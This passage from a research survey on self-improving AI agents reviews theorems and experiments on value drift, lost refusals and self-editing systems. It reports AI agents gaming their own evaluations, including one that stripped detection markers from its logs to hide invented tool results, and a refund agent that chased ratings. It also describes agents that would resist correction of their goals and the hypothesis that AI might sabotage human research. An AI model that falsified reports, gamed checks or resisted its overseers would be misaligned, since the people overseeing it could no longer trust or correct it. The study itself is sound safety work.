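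### When self-modification is harmless

A realistic agent forecasts what its successor will do and judges the forecast by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy will choose just as well by the agent's initial utility function, u₁. The agent may still edit itself, for instance to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues showed that no optimal policy makes a harmful change, even if it breaks ties at random. This is stronger than Hibbard's result that one optimal policy never modifies itself. Hibbard's proposition also holds for the ignorant agent, which stays safe only as long as it never breaks a tie in favour of an edit. The result of Everitt and colleagues does not depend on the number of steps or the discount factor, so a standing goal does not make value change more likely for a perfectly rational agent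 of this kind.

But "harmless" here means harmless according to u₁. If the designers got u₁ wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they built the agent to revise its goals as it learns what people want, it has a reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that keeps its utility function intact but feeds it false information by making the chess program report wins that never happened.

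The theorem may not apply to an agent with a standing goal of self-improvement. The proof assumes that utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which edits the agent has made. A goal such as passing the invoice test fits that assumption, and so does "improve yourself" if the operator measures improvement by results, such as problems solved. But if the agent gets credit for the edits themselves, the proof no longer holds, because the agent has a reason to make edits that serve no other purpose.

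A real agent can easily fail to meet the other conditions. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and they say the next step is to work out how an agent could learn this more generally. They also warn that building an agent to maximise its utility at every step, as in reinforcement learning (training by reward), creates the hedonistic incentive. Real agents also don't always find the best action.

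### Small errors in choosing a successor

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. They studied an ε-optimiser, an agent whose choices are worth at most ε less than the best available, measured in discounted future utility. If it can't edit itself, its loss stays within ε however long it runs. If it can, the expected loss from step t onwards may be as large as

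min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially, and the second is the total utility that can be lost. With γ = 0.99, that total is 100 points, so ε = 1 is an error of 1%.

| Steps since the start | Largest expected loss, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 7.5 |
| 300 | 20 |
| 459 | 100 |

Discounting reduces a loss of 100 points that starts 459 steps from now to just under 1 point today, so the agent can accept a plan that leads to it and still count as nearly optimal. Tětek and colleagues construct a series of policies, each handing over to the next, that act well up to a certain step and badly forever after. Their proof does not depend on errors compounding as each successor chooses a slightly worse one.

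A more short-sighted agent can fail sooner. With γ = 0.9 and the same 1% error, it can lose everything after 44 steps. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that these losses wouldn't matter to someone who discounted the future as heavily as the agent does. But designers may care about step 459 as much as step 1, and use discounting only because long-range planning takes too much computation.

The permitted error can also allow rare failures. If a successor has a 1% chance of losing all 100 points, its expected loss is 1 point, which is within that limit.

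By contrast, Tětek and colleagues found that self-modification adds nothing to the worst-case loss of agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. If the utility function is off by at most 0.05 per step, for example, the agent loses at most 10 points out of 100, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A constant limit can still be high. If the probabilities that the agent assigns to its next observation are off by 0.01, the bound on its loss is 99.5 points, and the true worst case is at least half of that.

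These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can make any edit at any time and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result gives a reason to care about how long an agent runs, which the analysis of the perfect agent didn't. After 20 steps the bound has barely changed, so a task agent that stops there can deteriorate only slightly in this way.

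### Trusting a successor that one cannot predict

A successor worth building may be more capable than the agent that builds it. The builder then can't predict everything the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as capable. In Creighton's (2019) interview, *The Unavoidable Problem of Self-Improvement in AI*, Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discusses two responses. Designers could forbid self-improvement, which he regards as giving up on the problem, or they could permit only kinds they have judged safe, such as memory upgrades. He thinks that reliably separating safe changes from unsafe ones would take nearly as much understanding as solving the whole problem. He wants the parent agent to do some of the safety reasoning itself, and people to have grounds to trust that reasoning.

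Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied a parent agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is acceptable. The parent is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Since the parent can't foresee the successor's individual actions, it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves acceptable really is acceptable.

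Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T that is consistent and includes basic arithmetic. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that it already proves. So the agent can't give a blanket endorsement to a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it relies on that reasoning itself.

An agent that reasons in T can endorse a successor that uses a weaker system, provided that T proves the weaker system sound. But then each generation can prove a little less than the one before. If a designer knows that an agent will make five such edits, they can start it with a system strong enough to be weakened five times. This doesn't work for a standing self-improver, because it has no last edit. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle but no complete solution.

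*Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) uses agents that require proof before approving a successor. This is a simplified model, since a real agent would have to rely on uncertain evidence. An agent that accepts strong evidence in place of proof can approve many more successors, but it risks a mistake each time.

### A small risk taken many times

If each edit has a 1% risk of introducing a harmful change, as in the quantilizer example, there is about a 37% chance that 100 edits introduce none. A check that catches nine in ten harmful changes reduces the risk to 0.1% per edit and raises that chance to about 90%.

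| Edits | Chance of no harmful change, unchecked | Chance of no harmful change, checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

With the check, the agent can make ten times as many edits before its chance of keeping its goal falls to 37%. A standing self-improver that makes one edit an hour reaches that point in about six weeks. A task agent that makes five edits without the check and then stops is more likely to keep its goal than a standing self-improver that makes 100 edits with it.

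The table assumes that errors are independent. If most of them come from one bad habit, they will cluster, so more runs will have no harmful changes and the rest will have several. If the checker randomly misses one in ten harmful edits and the agent can resubmit rejected ones, a harmful edit has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts, and a standing self-improver has plenty of time to keep trying.

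It also assumes that nobody reverses harmful changes. With the check in place, about one in 1,000 edits is a harmful change that gets through. If a supervisor reverses each one within 20 edits, the agent spends about 2% of its time in a harmful state. That would be tolerable if the change were a badly worded instruction, but not if it deleted the backups.

Finally, the agent must not be able to edit the checker. If each edit also has a 0.1% chance of disabling the checker unnoticed, the chance of making 100 edits with no harmful change falls only from 90% to about 88%, a difference that a short trial would hardly reveal. For 1,000 edits, it falls from 37% to about 15%.

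A more optimistic assumption is that the agent gets better at editing. If the unchecked risk starts at 1% and halves after every 100 edits, the chance of never making a harmful change levels off at about 13%, however long the agent runs. With the check, it levels off at about 82%. So an endless series of edits doesn't make harm certain if the risk per edit falls fast enough. But the risk could just as well rise, since an agent that has changed a great deal may be harder to check.

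### Whether a capable agent would avoid improving itself

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the successor problem would put capable AI systems off self-improvement. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes the standard case for AI risk, including instrumental convergence, and applies it to an AI that is considering a more capable successor. The AI faces the same danger that people face when they build an AI smarter than themselves. (He speaks of AI systems having fears and reasons, but only as a metaphor for how they would act.)

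His example is a factory AI whose training rewarded it for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal and learned to value the bending. It now trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and learns to value casting. The successor is better by the measure of the reward, but given what the first AI values, it is a powerful rival for the metal. The first AI can't simply copy its real goal across, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that it doesn't know how to interpret.

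Something like the first step has happened in experiments. Salib describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys when keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need before opening the last chest.

Making an exact copy of itself doesn't necessarily protect an AI's goal. If the goal is to maximise the metal that the original AI itself bends, a copy would compete with it. Faster hardware seems safer to one theorist, although he suspects that a large change in speed could also alter an agent's priorities.

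Whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger of self-improvement, improving itself, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it. They might sabotage human research to prevent further progress.

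Everitt et al. (2016) assume that an agent can choose its successor's utility function exactly, so the edits a realistic agent chooses don't threaten its current goals. Salib instead assumes that an agent can't specify its successor's goals at all. An agent that adds a line to its own instructions probably falls between these cases, because the underlying model stays the same. Retraining the weights is much closer to Salib's case.

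His argument works best for an agent whose final goal is something other than improvement, such as bent metal, and which would improve itself only as a means to that goal. A task agent fits this description, but it often has little to gain from self-improvement. When improvement is the final goal, whether that goal survives self-modification depends on what it refers to.

If the goal is for the best possible system to exist, a more capable successor fulfils it, even if that successor deletes the original. Salib similarly says that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that shared its highest priorities. If the goal is for this particular agent to improve, editing itself in place counts but building a separate model doesn't, so the agent would have reason to fear the new model but not the edit.

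Training might also have given the agent a goal that only resembles improvement, such as raising its score on one set of coding problems. Salib's worry then fully applies again, because the successor might care about a different score. If this agent is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, it will keep improving by its present measure and protect that measure from change by anyone, including an operator with a better one.

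The record so far gives Salib's prediction little support. He noted that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should be wary of its successors. Models since then, including Claude, have done a growing share of the work of building new models, so being able to describe the risk evidently doesn't make a model refuse the work. This doesn't refute Salib, because people direct that work and his argument concerns AI systems that pursue goals of their own. He excludes the case where people improve AI using AI tools that have no model of their own goals, which he calls a serious danger.

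### Agents without a utility function

A language-model agent has no explicit utility function. Its goals depend partly on its weights, partly on its self-description file and memory, and partly on the operator's latest message, and these can conflict. If the agent considers deleting a cautious sentence from its self-description file, it isn't obvious which of these should count as the "present goal" for evaluating the deletion. The agent might keep the sentence in one session and delete it in the next because a different memory was in its context.

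The same agent could also resemble each of the three agents of Everitt and colleagues at different times. When asked to think through the effects of an edit, it may predict them well and judge them by its current instructions. In the middle of a long clean-up job, it may not notice that the file it is editing is its own. The theorems show what follows from each way of evaluating an edit, but experiments are needed to find out how often a particular model uses each one.

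Some important changes don't count as self-modification in these models. Everitt and colleagues define a policy as a rule that covers every possible history, so an agent's behaviour can change as it learns from experience while its policy stays the same. A language-model agent that saves lessons and consults them later fits that description. Those saved lessons could change its behaviour a lot without the agent making any edit that the theorem covers.

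In the proofs, the agent itself also decides whether to accept each change. Many self-improving systems leave that decision to an outside program, which keeps the version with the higher score. A less cautious successor that scores higher can therefore replace a cautious version that might have rejected it by its own standards.

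## Experiments on safety behaviour under repeated self-updates

Shao and colleagues tested whether agents become less cautious when they edit their own weights, memory, tools or workflow. They applied other researchers' methods for improving agents at ordinary work, then tested how the resulting agents handled harmful requests and security risks. The agents nearly always got better at the work, but each kind of self-edit also weakened a safeguard or introduced a new vulnerability.

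### Training on self-made problems

In a system called Absolute Zero, a language model writes coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results, while a Python program checks the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four models before and after this training. They tested all four on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, and the two coding models on another 160 requests for malicious code.

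| Starting model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Refusals to write malicious code | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | Not tested | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | Not tested | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

The problems and solutions that the models wrote for themselves were ordinary coding exercises, so harmful training material does not appear to explain the decline in safety. Shao and colleagues then trained the smaller coding model to imitate the correct solutions, without the cycle of posing and solving problems. Its rate of safe answers fell to 52.25%, below the 63.5% it had after self-training. They suspect that the pressure to perform well on the task is the main cause. If so, the problem isn't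 specific to self-improvement, and earlier research had found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals.

Two of the four models started as base models, which are trained to predict text and have had little or no training in refusing requests, so they had less safety behaviour to lose than a finished product would. However, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that was already instruction-tuned also became less safe after training on planning problems built by a similar method.

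The computer-using agent that lost its refusals had trained on tasks chosen to target its own recent failures. Its rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% in tests with phishing websites. Some of this increase could reflect competence, because the agent had also become much better at operating software and could finish harmful tasks it would previously have failed. But a separate measure of its intent to carry out unsafe actions also worsened in most categories.

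### Lessons kept in memory

An agent can become less cautious even if its weights never change. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion weights, repair software for three rounds and write down the strategies it had learned. With these notes in its prompt, the agent refused 87 of 160 requests for malicious code (54.4%), compared with 159 (99.4%) without them. Successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The agent didn't produce the harmful result for the other 40 requests it didn't refuse, so the drop in refusals overstates the added harm.

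Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) independently found the same effect in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They filled the memories of seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, only with experience from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. They then tested each model on three sets of harmful or hazardous tasks, and the rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 comparisons. Most increases were much smaller than the coding agent's loss of refusals. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 17% to 23% on browser tasks and from 30.1% to 39.0% on household ones.

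Memory also makes the prompt longer, which can itself change a model's behaviour. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with an equal length of extra instructions. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on browser tasks was 37% at the start, 51% with memories and 38% with the extra instructions. This control isn't entirely neutral, because the added text elaborated on the agent's existing instructions and included further constraints, which may have made some models more careful. Claude's unsafe rate on household tasks was 26.8% with the extra instructions, lower than at the start.

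Three annotators examined the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory described steps for completing a task, some of which were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one. Records of successful tasks contain few examples of declining to act. In other cases, the memory had only corrected a formatting error that had kept the agent from finishing. These cases made up 39% of Claude's newly unsafe responses on household tasks and are better evidence of competence than of reduced caution.

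### Tools and workflows

To test how safely agents reuse tools they have made themselves, Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of similar jobs. The first job in each pair was harmless and gave the agent an opportunity to write a tool. The second involved a security risk that the agent had to notice before reusing the tool. On average, the models handled the second job unsafely in 65.5% of cases, with a range from 56% to 76%.

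In 34.5% of cases, the tool was faulty from the start because the model had programmed it badly, and saving the tool made the fault permanent. In the other 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. For example, one agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Testing the tool on the first job wouldn't have revealed this problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends checking safety both when an agent accepts an update and when it reuses the result.

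Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. The models lacked vigilance from the beginning, so this isn't evidence of drift, but an agent that keeps looking for new tools will have more chances to install a malicious one.

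In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 rounds searching for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals to write malicious code fell from 58 of 160 (36.3%) to 9 (5.6%). Successful attacks rose from 87, which was already fairly unsafe, to 133.

The winning workflow generated three answers independently and had the model choose among them. The model could favour a more detailed answer, which could also be more harmful if the request was for a malicious program. A reviewer could read the whole workflow and still find nothing objectionable.

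### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

The decline that Shao and colleagues measured over 200 steps of self-training was gradual. The smaller coding model lost seven points on HarmBench over the run. If it lost them evenly and was tested every ten steps, each score would be 0.35 points below the previous one, a difference of one or two of the 400 requests, which looks like noise. A rule that halts training once the model is three points below its original score would trigger after about 86 steps.

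The researchers also ran a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, with a memory of its past actions and the ratings it received. Every ten rounds, they gave it ten test questions. Its safety looked stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

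A trend line would not have predicted this collapse. Testing every ten rounds can also leave a bad lesson in use for almost ten rounds before anyone sees it, which could be expensive for a refund agent with many customers. It would be better to test the agent after any unusual action that earns a high rating, or to test each new memory before the agent can use it. One collapse doesn't establish how often this happens. The test had only ten questions, so it couldn't detect changes smaller than ten points and may have missed a slower decline beforehand.

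With memory, the unsafe rate can also rise early and then level off, as it did in the household tests of Zhao and colleagues, where no model returned to its starting level. In their longest run, of more than 800 steps, one model's unsafe rate on web tasks rose from about 52% to just over 55%. They describe this as continued decline in safety, but the change is slow and amounts to about 20 more unsafe responses on a test of 657 cases.

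The early rise matters when comparing agents that stop updating themselves with agents that continue. If the first few memories do most of the damage, stopping after five edits protects an agent less than it would if every edit carried the same small risk.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment Tipping Process* that agents reach a point at which rewarded experience overrides their training. They trained a small model to use a coding tool on maths problems, then gave it easy problems that it could solve more efficiently without the tool. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. This looks more like a steady decline than a tipping point, since tool use fell in every round, and most in the first.

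The idea of a tipping point fits the group experiment better. Eight agents repeatedly chose whether to collude, and collusion succeeded only if enough of them joined. When two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged others and collusion spread over three rounds, even among agents trained to avoid it. When six or eight were needed, early failures discouraged it.

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) followed self-updating agents along many separate paths and found that severe losses of ability were concentrated in a few paths, while average performance could still improve. Two initially identical copies of an agent may therefore need separate tests once they begin updating themselves.

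### Results with newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. It isn't an independent replication, because it comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where several of the original researchers work. In the memory test, each model saw a history in which some actions had earned high ratings, then received a request for which the highly rated action was wrong. The test had ten cases in each of four fields, so a single response changes a field's percentage by ten points.

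In customer service, memory raised GPT-5.2's unsafe rate from 0% to 100%, and nine of the other models also reached at least 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0% in all four fields. In sales, ten models gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases even without memory. Shao and colleagues recorded no unsafe responses without memory, so the models, the cases or the judging must have differed.

Newer models also still behaved unsafely in the tool tests. Their rates of unsafe reuse of self-made tools ranged from 24% to 56%, somewhat lower than in the original experiment. They adopted projects containing malicious code in 82% to 95% of cases. OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.2 to its GPT-6 models, which may do better or worse.

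Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tried to isolate the effect of biased feedback. They put misleading entries into agents' memories, asked three rounds of related questions, and had a simulated user praise risky shortcuts and criticise careful answers. Without the feedback, one large Qwen model gave harmful advice in 76.9% of cases in both the first and third rounds. With it, the rate rose from 76.9% in the first round to 83.1% in the third. Most of the harm was therefore present in the first round and came from the planted entries. This is good evidence that bad memories mislead agents, but weaker evidence that agents drift on their own.

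### Attempts at repair

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They trained the smaller base model on 1,000 examples contrasting safe and unsafe answers. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references and decide independently, and they added an instruction to the workflow's selection step to avoid harmful answers.

| Self-update and measure | Start | After updates | After repair | Share of loss recovered |
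|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training: safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Coding agent's memory: refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Rating shortcuts from memory: unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

The self-trained model's final score was only five requests out of 400 below its original score. The coding agent still failed to refuse 52 requests that it had refused before it had a memory. Its reminder didn't make it worse at coding, since it solved 60% of a small set of software repairs with or without the reminder.

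Warnings about outside code worked better for some models than for others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that a reminder to treat such code as potentially unsafe cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 adopted malicious projects from 86% to 3%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 95% to 3%. Seven other models stayed at 60% or above. The same reminder had no effect on Claude's reuse of its own tools, which remained unsafe in 40% of cases. A warning about memory eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but had no effect on them in customer service, and it increased unsafe responses from two other models in sales.

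A more direct approach is to change what goes into the agent's memory. Zhao and colleagues added records of the agent refusing harmful tasks, which largely prevented the rise in unsafe behaviour. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had learned to refuse too readily.

Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their memories. After three rounds with biased feedback, the large Qwen model gave harmful advice in 83.1% of cases without help, 53.7% with safety instructions, and 26.9% with both the instructions and the tool. On jobs that involved operating other software, the tool helped much less, and the rate was still 81.7%.

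A system can also test updates before accepting them. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, such tests cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The tests' verdicts matched the agents' results on new jobs only about 56% of the time. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports harmful-update rates of 2.5% to 4.5% for a method that looks for cases in which a proposed memory would fail, typically with 20 to 40 checks per update.

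All of these results describe an agent at the time of the repair or soon after. Pu and colleagues say there is little evidence about what happens when a repaired agent resumes updating itself. The pressure that first weakened the safeguard would still be present.

### Lost refusals and changed goals

Most of the experiments measured whether agents stopped refusing requests they had previously refused. An agent that stops refusing may still be carrying out the user's instructions, as it did before, but with a weaker safeguard.

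The refund agent's pursuit of ratings is closer to value change. The two failures can occur separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the rating shortcut in the Shanghai tests, but Zhao and colleagues found that ordinary memories made the model more likely to carry out harmful tasks.

Even the shortcut is ambiguous in the 40 test cases, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves and ratings were the main sign in them of what counted as success. A model could reasonably infer that its employer wanted high ratings. Some cases were too extreme for that inference to excuse a bad response. When a user reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the pattern in its memory and suggested deep breathing. In a similar emergency, Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call an ambulance and explained that safety mattered more than satisfaction scores.

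Language models did most of the judging in these studies. Shao and colleagues also had people judge the rating cases, and for each model the human and automated verdicts differed on at most two of the 40 cases. Agreement was good but less close on self-made tools. Judging errors are therefore unlikely to explain the large effects, though they could matter for differences of a few points.

None of these experiments compared the same agent under a finite goal and a standing goal of self-improvement. Absolute Zero comes nearest to a standing self-improver because it earned rewards for posing problems it could learn from, but a fixed training program determined how its weights changed, and the researchers decided when to stop. The other agents became less safe while doing finite tasks, so those results apply equally to a task agent that keeps its memory between jobs. An operator can protect that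 agent from harmful memories by erasing its memory after every job, but doing this to a standing self-improver that learns through memory would also erase its improvements.

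## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

In most of the experiments on safety behaviour, a program written by the researchers decided how the agent changed. Other researchers have let agents edit the code and instructions they run on. Such an agent can alter how it finds and fixes its faults, so one edit may affect all later edits.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, and for most useful changes nobody can produce such a proof. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats a cycle:

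1. An outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be the parent, and having many working offspring makes it less likely.
2. The parent examines logs of its own attempts at coding problems and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The outer program tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

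An agent with a low score stays in the archive but is less likely to be chosen as a parent. The best agent in the main run descended from two agents that had scored worse than their own parents. In a comparison version that kept only the latest working agent, one poor edit made later improvements harder, and the results were worse.

Over 80 cycles, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The edits were ones a human engineer might try. For example, the first agent could only overwrite whole files, while a later one could replace a single piece of text.

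Some of this gain clearly carries over to another benchmark and another model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the problems in Polyglot, a benchmark not used in that run. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on a newer Claude model, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

A score used to select agents can also be misleading, as in the Polyglot results. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 problems that guided the search and 30.7% of the full set, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Picking the top scorer from dozens of agents on 50 problems favours agents that were lucky on those problems, which may account for some of the gap.

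Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour in the new agents. But the score counted only solved coding problems, so the search did nothing to preserve other properties. One improvement it found was to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. Shao and colleagues' search found a similar workflow, which made the agent much less likely to refuse malicious requests.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is close to an agent with a standing goal of self-improvement, because it has no target score at which it stops. The researchers limited it tightly by setting the number of cycles, running every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit, and keeping the archive and the selection rule out of the agents' reach.

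### A perfect score without a repair

In another run, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in itself. When its prompt got very long, the Claude model sometimes wrote a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, averaged over three coding problems, for avoiding imitations and using real tools.

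Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating, and its ancestors had developed ways to spot and remove invented results. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its line, but it had removed the markers that the detector relied on from the logs, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could therefore go on inventing results without being detected.

The checking program was hidden from the agents, and Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when the program was visible. But agent 114 could get round the test, which it could neither read nor edit, because it controlled the logs the test relied on. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't cover this case, in which an agent leaves its goal unchanged but falsifies the information used to evaluate it.

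It is unclear whether a limit on the number of edits would have prevented this. It took only two edits, and a task agent with permission to alter its own logging could make both in an afternoon. But if the agents were numbered in the order they were created, more than a hundred others came first, and an operator who stopped the search at 100 would have got the honest solution. One case isn't enough to tell how much the length of the search mattered.

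### Making the improvement mechanism editable

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the procedure that turned their logs into proposals for editing their code. The system's designers had written that procedure for coding tasks, where an agent that gets better at the test also gets better at editing itself. This isn't true of a task such as poetry, because getting better at poetry doesn't make an agent a better programmer.

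Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed this restriction in *Hyperagents* (2026). A hyperagent is a single program with two parts: a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the program. The meta agent can also edit itself, so its successor may look for improvements differently. In the main experiments, a fixed outer program still chose which hyperagents to modify and ran the tests.

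The researchers tested hyperagents on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The scores below are medians of five runs, measured on problems reserved for the final test.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these jobs by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
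| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents did far better than the version with a fixed meta agent, but their lead over the system that people had adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The starting scores of zero make the progress on paper decisions look larger than it was, because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format and part of the early gain came from fixing that.

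Zhang and colleagues tested whether the meta agent had become better at making improvements by moving evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. They froze each meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to build a better grader. The original meta agent's median gain was zero, and the evolved ones gained 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, compared with 0.100 for transferring only the task agent, so nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure.

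This is good evidence that a system can improve the way it improves itself, but the starting grader scored zero because of its output format, so some of the transferred skill may be knowing how to fix that. The effect also looked smaller when the researchers let the meta agents keep changing for 200 attempts. The evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance, so past experience may have given them little more than a head start. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. Pu and colleagues caution more generally that the advantage of evolving agents over simple search can disappear when both get the same feedback and computing power.

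An overseer would welcome some of the edits to the improvement mechanism. One hyperagent wrote a program to track scores across generations and a memory to store its conclusions. There it recorded that generation 66 had judged papers with 52% accuracy, down from 61% in generation 64, and was accepting 94% of them. It attributed this to an overcorrection in generation 65, and the next version tightened the criteria for rejection.

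A fixed mechanism might not have detected this. But the agent can also edit its notes, and its successors would inherit a wrong diagnosis in the same way as a right one. Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could eventually change faster than people can audit them. They kept selection and testing fixed partly for safety, though they have preliminary results from making the selection rule editable.

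### Scores that rise while the agent gets worse

A self-editing system needs a rule for accepting changes, and several groups have found that sensible-looking rules accepted harmful changes. Song and colleagues (2026), whose work Pu and colleagues summarise, found that the score used to accept updates can rise while correctness, judged from outside the system, falls. In their case, a model's reviews of code became more favourable as the code got worse, so an operator who looked only at the reviews would think the code was steadily improving.

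*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examines agents that write their own tests as they work. Weaker agents often found part of a useful strategy and then damaged it, while keeping easy tests that they continued to pass. This can happen without deliberate cheating. Stronger agents were more stable, but their tests could still be misleading when the real tasks differed from the practice tasks. Forbidding agents to loosen their tests, or requiring the tests to catch trivial solutions, didn't reliably solve the problem. The paper concludes that an agent needs an outside test that it can't write, see or directly optimise for. Agent 114 suggests that the agent also shouldn't control the data the test reads.

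Even an accurate outside test can hide losses if edits are accepted based only on the average score. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit a document describing how they should work. The usual rule is to accept any edit that raises the average score. Suppose a test has 100 items, and five of them check whether the agent asks before deleting files. An edit that helps the agent solve eight more coding problems but stops it from asking would fail those five checks and still raise the score by three points, so it would be accepted.

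An agent can also keep a useless edit because of luck. Suppose an agent solves half of all problems and tries 20 edits that do nothing, testing each on a fresh set of 100 problems. The best of the 20 will score about nine points too high on average, by chance. Under the rule, the agent will keep that edit.

Wang and colleagues address the first problem by comparing the old and new versions item by item and counting a newly failed item more heavily than a newly solved one. Their rule, which also allows for luck, gave the highest final score in all 20 settings they tested. It can only protect abilities that the test measures, so the test must already include the five items about deleting files.

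*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows mathematically how far an agent's score on a timed test can diverge from its actual ability over many updates. Suppose an agent can solve 20 problems, but too slowly to get credit for any of them. Each edit makes one solution fast enough and breaks another that is still too slow, so the score rises while the number of problems the agent can solve falls.

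| Edits | Solved within the limit | Solved at any speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

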